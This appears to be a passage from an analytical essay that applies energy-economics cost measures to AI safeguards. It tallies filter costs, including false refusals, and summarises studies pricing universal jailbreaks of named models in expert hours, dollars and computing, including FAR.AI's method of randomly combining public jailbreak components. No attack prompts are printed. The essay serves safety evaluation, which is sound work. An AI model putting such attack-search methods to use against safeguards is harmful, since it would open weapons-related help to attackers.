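Balancing costs arise because forecasts of wind and sunshine are imperfect, so other power plants have to adjust at short notice. Grid costs come from building power lines to windy or sunny places and managing congestion on existing lines. Profile costs come from the timing of the output and would exist even if every forecast were right. On a still winter evening, a grid with many wind turbines needs almost as many other plants as it would without them. Those plants run for fewer hours a year because of the turbines, so each megawatt-hour they sell has to cover more of their fixed costs. On windy days,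 the turbines may produce more than anyone can use. If 20 percent of a new turbine's output goes to waste, each useful megawatt-hour costs a quarter more.

To calculate the total, Ueckerdt and colleagues compare the grid with and without wind power:

integration cost = (c₁ − c₀) × E

Here c₀ is the average cost per MWh on a grid without wind. On the grid with wind, c₁ is the average cost per MWh of everything except the wind turbines, and E is the electricity that the rest of the system supplies. Suppose a grid supplies 100 MWh at $70 each. Wind then provides 40 MWh, and the cost of the remaining 60 rises to $85 each because the other plants are idle more often. The integration cost is ($85 − $70) × 60 = $900, or $22.50 per MWh of wind. The value of the wind gives the same answer. The cost of the rest of the system falls from $7,000 to $5,100, so each MWh of wind saves $47.50, which is $22.50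 less than the old average cost.

Ueckerdt and colleagues estimated from German demand and weather data that integration costs are slightly negative when wind supplies very little of the electricity. At a 40 percent share, one more megawatt-hour of wind adds about €60 in integration costs, as much as it costs to generate. Profile costs are the largest part, at about €30 when wind reaches a 30 percent share, compared with about €5 for balancing. The researchers offer these rough figures mainly to demonstrate their method. The figures apply to the last unit of wind added, so the average cost across all wind power on the grid is lower.

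The IEA uses a related measure, the value-adjusted LCOE. For a technology x, the IEA calculates:

VALCOE = LCOE + (Ē − Eₓ) + (C̄ − Cₓ) + (F̄ − Fₓ)

E now stands for energy value, the average wholesale price during the hours when the plant produces. C is the value of being available when demand is highest, and F is the value of being able to change output quickly. All three are in dollars per MWh, and a bar marks the average for the whole system. A plant whose output is worth less than average gets a higher adjusted cost.

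In Joskow's example, off-peak demand is half of peak demand, so the average megawatt-hour sells for about $65.50. The energy term alone raises the cost of the plant that never produces in peak hours from $57 to $83 and lowers the peak-only plant's cost to $33. The controllable plant's adjusted cost is just under $65. Only the plants with an adjusted cost below $65.50 make a profit, so the adjusted costs, unlike the LCOE, rank the plants correctly.

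The capacity term can also matter. Suppose a kilowatt of dependable capacity is worth $80 a year. If grid planners can count on a solar plant for 10 percent of its capacity, and the plant produces 1.752 MWh per kilowatt a year, its capacity value is about $5 per MWh. A gas plant with 95 percent dependable capacity and twice the output per kilowatt has a capacity value of about $22 per MWh.

The IEA's measure leaves out the costs of connecting plants to the network and of unpriced pollution. *SLCOE system based LCOE for comparing energy technologies in different systems* adds that the measure adjusts against an average system, so it cannot show how the same plant's value differs between kinds of grid.

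### The case against charging these costs to one plant

Defenders of renewable energy can reply that a system cost depends on the grid as much as on the plant. Ueckerdt and colleagues agree that it can't be calculated from the plant's own data, and they find that it falls as the grid adapts. When wind is new, the grid still has large coal and nuclear plants built to run all year. Once companies replace some of them with gas plants, which are cheaper to leave idle, the integration cost drops. Storage and better connections between regions reduce it further.

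Storage has become much cheaper since 2013. IRENA now calculates a "firm" LCOE for solar plants with enough batteries to supply power around the clock. Dardour and colleagues report that, at good sites and with 95 percent reliability, this cost fell from more than $100 per MWh in 2020 to less than $85 in 2025. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) gives a range of $54 to $82 for very sunny regions, compared with $70 to $85 for new coal plants in China and more than $100 for new gas plants. Progress in batteries has removed much of the cost of using solar power at night, which a curve for solar modules alone would not show.

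These figures support the reply for sunny countries but are weaker evidence for Germany, where solar output is lowest in winter and demand peaks on winter evenings. Ueckerdt and colleagues point out that storage would have to hold electricity for weeks or seasons to reduce profile costs substantially. The remaining 5 percent of the time may also include the hours when electricity is most valuable.

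Even on a single grid, it is hard to say which plant caused a cost. If a grid needs batteries at dusk, an analyst could assign their cost to the solar plants that stop producing, to the nuclear plant that cannot increase its output, or to the households that all start cooking then. Every kind of plant imposes some integration costs. *System Integration Costs* (Ueckerdt and Hirth, 2021) lists several names and competing definitions for these costs. *Beyond LCOE*, from the greenhouse gas technology research program IEAGHG, finds that no alternative has clearly replaced LCOE, because each is complex, needs a lot of data or is hard for outsiders to check.

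Joskow's criticism still holds, since a low LCOE does not make a plant the best choice. But no single corrected figure is accurate for every grid. An analyst can address both problems by reporting the LCOE and the system cost separately and describing the grid used to calculate the system cost.

### What a filter's computing percentage leaves out

Anthropic's figure of about 1 percent for its newest weapons filter covers even fewer costs than an LCOE. It is closest to the upkeep term M, because it includes the cost of running the filter but not of building it. It also excludes all costs to anyone other than the developer. The table lists these costs, with the figures available for the filters described in the previous section.

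| Part of the cost | Who bears it | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Developer | About 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4 |
| False refusals | Users | About 0.05% of requests flagged, including correct blocks |
| Delay | Users | 0.6% less output per second with the probe on Reflection AI's model |
| Engineering labor | Developer | No cost figure |
| Red-team labor | Developer | More than 3,000 hours of attacks on an early prototype, but no cost figure |
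| Vetting of trusted users | Developer and users | No cost figure |
| Data retention | Developer and users | No cost figure |
| Misuse displaced to weaker models | The public | No figure |

Developers have published the most about false refusals, but they report only the rate. Converting that rate into a cost requires knowing how much users lose when a request is blocked. A student may lose ten seconds rewording a question, while a virologist may have to give up on using the model for that task. The average rate also hides which users are affected, as Claude Fable 5's science scores showed.

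The delay figure measures how much text the chips produce for all users combined. A single user's wait could be longer or shorter, depending on whether the system holds back text until the filter has checked it.

A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. The red team and the engineers repeat their work with each redesign. Anthropic has reported how many hours its testers spent or how many queries they made on several designs. Converting queries into money requires knowing what the testers earned and how long each query took.

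A developer can reduce false refusals by vetting users such as biologists or security testers and exempting them from some blocks. Vetting takes staff time and makes the users wait, and each exemption gives a thief a reason to steal that user's account. Data retention means keeping conversations so that staff can investigate suspicious users and retrain the classifier. Storage is cheap, but stored conversations can leak, and a hospital or law firm may refuse to use a service that keeps them.

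These omitted costs could easily exceed the computing cost. Suppose a company handles 10 billion requests a year at a cost of one cent each, and a filter adds 1 percent to its computing.

| Part of the cost | Assumption | Cost in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1% of $100 million | $1 million |
| False refusals | 0.05% of requests, at $1 each | $5 million |
| Engineering and red-team labor | $3 million for a filter that lasts one year | $3 million |
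| Vetting and data retention | | $1 million |
| Total | | $10 million |

Only the two percentages come from a real filter. The dollar amounts are invented, and the total depends heavily on them. If a false refusal costs the user 5 cents instead of $1, the total falls to $5.25 million. But at an average loss of 20 cents, false refusals already cost as much as the computing. A developer could therefore halve its computing cost and still raise the filter's total cost if the new version blocked a slightly larger share of harmless requests.

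### A levelized cost without a unit of output

With these costs in the numerator, a levelized cost for a safeguard would look much like the one for electricity:

levelized cost = [Σ (Bₜ + Cₜ + Uₜ + Aₜ)/(1 + r)^t] / [Σ Qₜ/(1 + r)^t]

B is the labor of building and attacking the filter, C is computing, U is what users lose through false refusals and delay, and A is the cost of vetting users and storing data. Q is the protection the filter provides in year t. The discount rate matters much less than for a solar plant, because a developer may redesign a filter after only a year or so. The filter's lifetime matters more than the discount rate. If the filter in the example lasted three years instead of one, labor would fall from $3 million to $1 million a year, and the yearly total from $10 million to $8 million.

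Every term in the numerator can be measured in principle, and a developer could estimate most of them from its own accounts and a survey of users. The difficulty is deciding what to count as Q, the output. The easiest choice is the number of requests screened, which gives $10 million divided by 10 billion, or $1 per thousand requests. But a filter that never blocked anything would screen just as many requests with no false refusals, so by this measure it would look twice as good as a working filter, at 50 cents per thousand.

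Counting blocked requests would make a filter look better for blocking harmless ones. Counting only dangerous requests would be better, but most of the people who send them could not or would not have carried out an attack. The value of stopping a curious teenager differs from that of stopping a trained chemist far more than the value of electricity differs between noon and dusk. Energy researchers can adjust for the time of day because wholesale markets price electricity by the hour. Prevented attacks have no market price, so someone would have to estimate their value to calculate a value-adjusted cost for filters. Other measures of a filter's output, such as the reduction in the risk of a catastrophe, depend on similar estimates.

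Q also depends on other companies, because people blocked by one model can turn to another. Suppose a filter stops 100 people who would otherwise have caused harm, and 30 of them succeed with a weaker model that has no filter. The filter has prevented the harm that the other 70 would have caused, plus some of the harm from the 30 if the weaker model limits what they can do. If a rival then releases an unfiltered model that is just as capable, 90 might succeed, and the same filter would prevent only 10 people from causing harm. With the yearly cost unchanged at $10 million, the cost per person prevented from causing harm would rise from about $143,000 to $1 million.

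## What an attacker must spend to break a model's safeguards

Attacker cost is the time, money or computing that someone must spend to get harmful help from a model despite its safeguards. Testers have measured it in hours of expert work, dollars and computer operations, though nobody can count the attacks that a filter has prevented. Some models have become much harder to break, but the figures depend heavily on which attacks the testers tried, and an attacker can often switch to a model that is easier to break.

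### Work factors, rewards and exploit prices

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key. Cryptographers have long rated ciphers by their work factor, which is the computing an attacker needs to read the message without the key. If guessing is the only way, the attacker has to try half of the possible keys on average. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, so this takes about 1.7 × 10^38 guesses. At a billion billion guesses a second, the attacker would need about 5 trillion years. Making the key one bit longer doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's.

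A work factor is estimated from the best known attack, so it falls when someone finds a better one. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption*, report that the US government warned in December 2026 of discoveries by AI companies that affect some ciphers now in use. Breaking those ciphers may now take less work, even though the ciphers themselves have not changed.

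Most software has no formula for its work factor. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the cost of breaking it, and using a market to reveal that cost. A company offers a reward for a new flaw and raises the reward until someone claims it. Finding a flaw probably costs more than the reward until someone claims it, and less after that. Many companies now offer such rewards, known as bug bounties. Brokers also buy undisclosed flaws and code that exploits them, and the prices they pay provide another estimate.

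These prices depend on more than the difficulty of an attack. A broker pays more for a flaw in a popular phone partly because buyers want it more, and a researcher may accept a small bounty to gain reputation. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its weapons filters, but it published the number of serious vulnerabilities per query without the cost of finding each one.

### Hours of expert work

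The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures an attacker's effort by the time the Institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The Institute is a government body that tests leading models, often in partnership with their developers. Its experts look for an attack that reliably gets a model to give forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

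The report compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that produced answers about biological misuse. For the later model, experts had to invent a new attack, which took more than 7 hours, or about 40 times as long. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

Each model was searched only once, so luck could explain part of the difference. Suppose a search is equally likely to succeed in any minute, however long it has already lasted. If the two models were equally hard to break, the one that took longer here would still take at least 42 times as long as the other in about 2 percent of such comparisons. On the same assumption, the 95 percent interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to 1,600. The increase is probably real, but 40 is a poor estimate of its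 size.

The Institute does not name the models, so they may come from different companies, and the gaps between companies are also large. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Institute researcher Davies (2025) says that some recent models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. One model took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

Davies credits the progress to targeted investment by developers, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to smarter models. As evidence, he cites a public competition in which people attacked many models. The Institute compared each model's resistance with its score on a test of graduate-level science. Differences in score accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable models were slightly more resistant, but the effect was far too small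 to explain a 40-fold increase.

This correlation shows that capability alone does not protect a model, but it cannot show what does. The gap between biology and other subjects is better evidence that investment in safeguards helps, because the model's general capability was the same in both cases. But the gap may have another cause, since the Institute notes that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend.

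Despite investment in safeguards, the Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on what appears to be the same competition, reports that attackers made more than 2 million attempts in a month and broke every AI agent.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says that his team is working on better ones. One weakness is that timings depend on the testers' methods as well as the safeguards, and Davies reports that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time developers strengthened their defenses. An hour of expert work in 2025 therefore achieves more than an hour did in 2024, so the 40-fold increase may understate the improvement in the safeguards. Better tools could also later reduce the seven hours to minutes without any change to the model.

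The Institute's later results do not extend this comparison. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes in Davies's example for requests outside biology, so developers may have extended their stronger protection to cyberattacks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify the effect.

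Future measurements depend on developers' cooperation. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model without giving it to the Institute, which the company had never bypassed before.

### The dollar cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, estimates how much money an attacker would need to break a model's safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's June and July 2026 tests of models from four companies. The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidate attacks. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. The harmful requests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

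To save money, the researchers tested the candidate jailbreaks in three rounds. Each candidate began with 8 requests per subject. If it worked on at least half of them, it went on to 24 new requests, and if it worked on half of those, to the full set of 72. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to work on at least 75 percent of the full set in one or more subjects.

Among the random candidates, the researchers found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The headline cost is the money spent testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which comes to $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. This implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

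Division by zero gives no answer for Claude and GPT, so Timm and colleagues calculated a lower bound from a more detailed model of an attacker. This attacker takes the candidates in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If a candidate works on at least half of them, the attacker tests it on about a hundred, and stops at the first one that proves reliable. The expected cost is:

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (n/w) × d

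The average price of one attempt is c, and s is the share of candidates that pass the short test. The researchers chose 103 attempts to confirm with reasonable confidence that a candidate meets the 75 percent standard. We expect w of the n candidates to pass both tests, so the attacker tries n/w of them on average. The factor d is at least 1 and raises the cost if the successful candidates are near-copies, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea by chance than one of ten different ideas.

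Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10 percent of candidates pass the short test, 1 in 50 is reliable and none are near-copies. Testing a candidate takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs about 88 cents. The attacker tries 50 candidates on average, for a total of about $44.

If no candidate works, w is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then set w to 3, using a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If 0.3 percent of possible candidates worked, someone who tried 1,000 would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding none. A tester who finds none in 1,000 tries can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent work, and that an attacker would have to try more than 333 on average to find one. FAR.AI estimates that doing so would cost about $14,200.

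The bound depends on the amount of testing as well as on the safeguards. If FAR.AI had tried 2,000 candidates without success, the bound would have been about twice as high for the same models. The table shows the detailed formula's results for the two models FAR.AI broke, both for the attacker described above and for one who skips the short test. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, every entry would be "over $14,200".

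| Subject | Grok 4.5, short test first | Grok 4.5, full test only | Gemini 3.1 Pro, short test first | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

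Skipping the short test makes Grok and Gemini several times more expensive to break but leaves the bound unchanged. The bound therefore seems to omit the savings from short tests, so it is fairer to compare it with the full-test costs. It is 15 to 20 times the full-test cost of breaking Grok and 2 to 7 times that of breaking Gemini, whereas FAR.AI's headline figures differ by more than a hundredfold. The true gap could still be that large or larger, because nobody knows what it would cost to break Claude or GPT. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

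The ranking of subjects by cost is less stable. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI puts the cost of breaking Grok in cyber, its weakest subject, at $24, apparently by dividing spending by successes. The detailed formula gives $206, which makes cyber the most expensive of the four subjects in which the random search succeeded. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-copies. The announcement also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every subject, but the technical results include no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

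All these amounts cover only the fees for using the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out the attacker's time and the risk that the company will notice thousands of weapons questions and close the account. FAR.AI says the figures show how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

### Computer operations as a common unit

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count the computer operations an attacker uses, because that measure, unlike wages and model prices, stays the same from year to year. They gave an attacker up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests and recorded the average amount of computing per request it took for half of the requests to succeed. One attack used ready-made text, and another had a second AI model revise the prompt after each failure. The attack that used the most computing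 was a mathematical search that requires access to the target model's parameters.

The tests covered small open models, including successive training stages of Tulu 3, which has 8 billion parameters. The figures in the table are in trillions of operations per request.

| Model | Ready-made text | Revision by a second model | Mathematical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 after pretraining only | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
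| After training on sample answers | 52.4 | Never reached half | Never reached half |
| After training on people's preferences | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| Final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | Never reached half |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

Tulu 3 was hardest to break after training on sample answers. The later stages made it more vulnerable, and the final version took half as much computing to break with ready-made text. After extra safety training, Qwen3-4B took somewhat more computing to break with the two less compute-intensive attacks, but was much easier to break with the mathematical search. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the safety training used ordinary language, while the search finds unusual strings of text. The computing needed to break the safety-trained model with ready-made text also varied about fivefold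 between kinds of harm.

Larger models took more computing to break, partly because the count includes running the target model, so each attempt on a larger model uses more computing even if it is just as likely to succeed. In the Qwen2.5 family, the mathematical search needed 20 times as much computing for a model about 15 times larger, and size alone would account for most of that increase. The attack with ready-made text needed only 2.8 times as much computing for the larger model, and it still succeeded on 94 percent of requests within ten attempts.

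The absolute amounts of computation are tiny. A chip that sustains 100 trillion operations a second could supply the 25.7 trillion for the final Tulu 3 in about a quarter of a second. These figures are useful for comparing attacks and training methods, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker must spend to break a commercial model with several layers of safeguards.

### Progress from one generation to the next

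A newer model is not always harder to break. Among the candidates chosen by FAR.AI's expert, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology fell from 10 for Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the numbers stayed about the same or rose, and the random candidates included more universal jailbreaks overall. F5 (2026), which sells security products, also ranked Grok 4.5 last when it added the model. The later Grok 4.7 High is third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, so its developer may since have improved the safeguards.

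Google's open Gemma models provide a longer series. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used the same automated search against four generations and measured the share of the resulting attacks that produced harmful answers. This method holds the attacker's effort fixed, whereas the Institute measures the effort needed to reach a given level of success. Each search took about four hours on one high-end chip.

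| Attacks that succeeded | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Plain harmful requests, without a search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was easier to break than Gemma 2, and Gemma 4 was the hardest. Mitra ran the search three times per model, and every run against Gemma 3 succeeded more often than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Three runs are too few for the difference to be statistically significant. The results also depend on an AI model's judgments of which answers were harmful, and a larger model agreed with only 74 percent of those judgments in a small check. But plain requests produced the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

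Mitra suggests that adding image processing to Gemma 3 may have disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 can process images too, so any such effect was avoidable. The models' growth from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters could also have contributed.

When Mitra replayed attacks developed for one generation against another, only 1.4 to 7.9 percent produced harmful answers. An attacker would therefore have to repeat much of the search after each release, which adds to the cost even if the new model is no harder to break. In the agent competition, however, 15 to 50 percent of attacks carried over, depending on the model.

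### Attacks that the tests leave out

A published attacker cost covers only the attacks that the testers tried. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them against every model and request would have been too expensive. Its head, Adam Gleave, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite research by Nasr and others on 12 defenses, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks designed for each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

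FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although the Institute had earlier found one for cyberattacks in six hours. OpenAI's updates or the choice of attacks may explain the difference. Six hours of an expert's work would cost less than $14,200 at any rate below about $2,370 an hour.

Claude Fable 5 had also been broken before FAR.AI tested it. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a cyber jailbreak led the US government to restrict the model in June, days after its release. Anthropic addressed the jailbreak, then made the model available again on July 1, about two weeks before FAR.AI's test.

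Persistence also affects how often attacks succeed. Cisco, which makes networking and security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 percent of the time with single prompts and 24.7 percent of the time in conversations. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 2.2 to 11.2 percent. For some models the rate was lower in conversations, so no fixed multiplier can convert single-prompt rates into conversation rates.

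Expert guidance also makes attacks much cheaper. Of the 500 combinations that FAR.AI's tester chose, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The random search tried twice as many combinations, but the tester found 6 times as many jailbreaks for Grok and 13 times as many for Gemini. If every combination cost the same to test, the cost per jailbreak would fall from $58 to about $5 for Grok and from $278 to about $11 for Gemini. The actual costs would be somewhat higher, because successful combinations go through more testing and the expert must be paid.

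Attackers can have learning curves too. Once someone has written software like FAR.AI's, others can reuse it. An attack that needs a fixed number of operations gets cheaper as computing does. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that attackers can develop an attack on a small open model and use it on a larger one, though it succeeded on only 15 percent of requests.

Attacker cost also doesn't account for false refusals, so a fair comparison would need models that refuse harmless requests at the same rate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines how well a model resists common attacks with how often it answers harmless requests.

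Jailbreaks also differ in how dangerous they are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading them by how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of request they work on and how easy they are to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Unlike a dollar figure, such a grade would distinguish a cheap attack that yields textbook facts from an equally cheap one that provides expert help.

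Newer models have replaced those in FAR.AI's July test, and some of the latest results are success rates rather than costs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. Its November 2026 estimates were 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 18 tries for Gemini and 71 for GPT. These numbers cannot extend FAR.AI's series, because a success on one request is not a universal jailbreak.

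### The cheapest model available

FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try others, so everyone's security depends on the weakest models within reach. In July, an attacker satisfied with any of the four models could get a universal jailbreak for $58, the price for Grok. Stronger safeguards on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models would not have changed that price, but raising Grok's safeguards to Gemini's level would have increased it almost fivefold.

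Biology was an exception, since the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four. But an attacker can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and change. The AI Security Institute says basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's refusal training, and that users can switch off any separate filters. The developer cannot fix copies already downloaded.

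Open models are slightly less capable than the best commercial ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Strong safeguards on the leading model can therefore keep its newest abilities from many attackers for several months. The Institute describes this delay as a buffer when governments and companies can prepare, for instance by strengthening their defenses.

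### Attacker dollars per defender dollar

A developer could compare what a safeguard costs attackers with what it costs the developer:

ratio = extra yearly cost to attackers / extra yearly cost to the defender

Adding one bit to a cipher key doubles the attacker's work and costs the defender almost no money, so the ratio of the attacker's added cost to the defender's added spending is enormous. For an AI safeguard, the ratio depends on whether attackers share their jailbreaks and how quickly the developer blocks them. Suppose a group of attackers shares each jailbreak, a new one costs $14,000 to find, and the developer blocks it after 30 days. To always have one that works, the group needs about 12 a year, which cost about $170,000. If the developer blocks each one after a day, the group needs 365, which cost about $5.1 million.

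If the filter costs $10 million a year, as in the previous section's invented example, faster blocking raises the ratio from about 0.02 to 0.5. Faster blocking doesn't make each jailbreak harder to find, so a test like FAR.AI's would show no improvement. Ten groups working separately would have to spend ten times as much in total, but if someone posted a jailbreak online, all of them could use it for free.

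To calculate the ratio for a real safeguard, a researcher would need to know how much the developer spent on it, how long a jailbreak typically keeps working and how many groups are looking for one. The published tests include none of these figures.

Even an accurate ratio would not show whether the safeguard was worth buying. A safeguard with a ratio of 0.02 could be excellent value if it prevented a catastrophe, and one with a ratio of 10 could be worthless if attackers had plenty of money. An attacker with $5,000 could still afford a jailbreak if its price rose from $58 to $4,000, but not if it rose from $4,000 to $6,000. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than impossible. Stopping a government's hacking unit would require a much higher price than stopping a person acting alone.

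## Abatement cost curves and the ranking of AI safety measures

A developer with a limited safety budget has to choose among measures as different as filters, red teams and basic research. Governments face a similar choice when they cut emissions, and many have used a marginal abatement cost curve, a chart that ranks measures by their cost per tonne of emissions avoided. Critics have found several faults in these charts, and most of those faults also apply to rankings of AI safety measures.

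### How the curve works

Each measure on the chart is a rectangular block. Its width is the number of tonnes of emissions the measure could avoid in a year, and its height is the cost per tonne. The analyst lines up the blocks from cheapest to most expensive. The World Bank's *What you need to know about abatement costs and decarbonisation* (2023) explains that a government with a fixed budget cuts the most emissions by funding measures in this order until the money runs out. A government with a reduction target instead continues until the widths add up to it.

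Suppose a region wants to avoid 100 tonnes of emissions a year. Insulation could avoid 30 tonnes at −$20 a tonne, wind power 50 tonnes at $25, and carbon capture 60 tonnes at $70. The region would use all the insulation and wind power and 20 tonnes of carbon capture, for a total of −$600 + $1,250 + $1,400 = $2,050. The marginal cost is $70, the cost of the last tonne.

Insulation has a negative cost because it saves more on energy bills than it costs. The consulting firm McKinsey, which made these charts famous, calculated the height of a block as follows:

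cost per tonne = (extra yearly cost − yearly savings) / tonnes avoided per year

McKinsey's *A cost curve for greenhouse gas reduction* (2007) presented a global curve for 2030. It showed 26.7 billion tonnes of possible cuts at up to €40 per tonne, slightly more than the 26 billion needed to meet a mid-range climate target. About 6 billion tonnes of these cuts would cost nothing or save money, mostly through more efficient buildings and vehicles. Using every measure on the curve would cost around €500 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of global output.

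*Impact of the financial crisis on carbon economics* (Enkvist, Dinkel and Lin, 2010), McKinsey's update, raised the price limit to €80 and found 38 billion tonnes of possible cuts. The share of cuts that would save money rose from 29 to 35 percent, and the average cost fell from €4 per tonne to −€6. The average turned negative mainly because the International Energy Agency had raised its energy price forecasts. Its forecast for oil in 2030, for example, rose from $62 to $109 a barrel in 2006 prices. McKinsey had not changed its technology forecasts.

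### Missing costs and interactions

*Marginal abatement cost curves* (Kesicki and Ekins, 2012) warned policymakers that the charts omit non-financial costs, oversimplify uncertainty and don't make their assumptions clear. McKinsey's revision supports the point about uncertainty, since new energy prices moved the average by €10 per tonne. The firm also acknowledged excluding the cost of putting the measures into practice.

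Missing costs could explain why people neglect measures that would supposedly save them money. Gillingham and Stock (2018), in *The Cost of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, are skeptical of most such "free lunch" estimates. One of their examples is programs that insulate and seal homes, which often have negative costs in engineering studies. When Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram tested such a program in a randomized trial, it cost more than it saved, and Gillingham and Stock put the cost at $350 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. Fowlie and colleagues blamed the gap mainly on flaws in the engineering models. The problem may also affect larger studies. Kotchen, Rising and Wagner (2023) found that the United Nations climate panel's measure-by-measure cost estimates were considerably lower than those of leading economic models.

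Kesicki and Ekins also object that curves built from separate assessments leave out interactions between measures, which can lead analysts to count the same tonnes twice. Suppose a house emits 10 tonnes a year. Insulation alone would cut its emissions by 40 percent, or 4 tonnes, and a better boiler alone would cut them by 30 percent, or 3 tonnes. Together they would leave 10 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 4.2 tonnes, so they would avoid 5.8 tonnes, not 7. The boiler's cost per tonne also depends on whether the house is already insulated. If the boiler costs an extra $300 a year, it costs $100 per tonne in the uninsulated house and $167 in the insulated one, where it avoids only 1.8 tonnes.

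Measures can also reinforce each other. *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures* (Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2013) notes that electric cars and clean electricity avoid more emissions together than the sum of what each would avoid alone. An analyst can include these interactions by building the curve from a model of the whole energy system, and PE Media Network reported in 2021 that such curves were becoming more common. But the cost of each measure then depends on which others the analyst assumes are in place.

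### Ranking measures that save money

In *The ranking of negative-cost emissions reduction measures*, Taylor (2012) identified an arithmetic error in how the curve ranks measures that save money. Suppose two measures each save $100, but one avoids 10 tonnes of emissions and the other avoids 1. Their costs are −$10 and −$100 per tonne. The curve places the lowest number first, so the measure that avoids only 1 tonne ranks higher, although it saves no more money. Avoiding more tonnes improves the rank of a measure with a positive cost but worsens the rank of one that saves money.

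Taylor illustrates this with two identical homes, one heated by gas and one by electricity from the British grid. If the two fuels cost the same, insulation saves both owners the same amount. The cost per tonne of carbon is −£297 in the gas-heated home and −£124 in the electric one, so the gas-heated home ranks first, even though insulating the electric home would avoid more than twice the emissions.

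Taylor sets two conditions for a sound score and proves that no score based on savings and avoided emissions can meet both, so no other formula solves the problem. The score should improve whenever a measure saves more money or avoids more emissions, and people should accept it whichever of the two they care about more. Multiplying savings by tonnes meets the first condition but not the second. A measure that saves $100 and avoids 1 tonne would score the same as one that saves $10 and avoids 10 tonnes, but an investor would prefer the first and an environmentalist the second.

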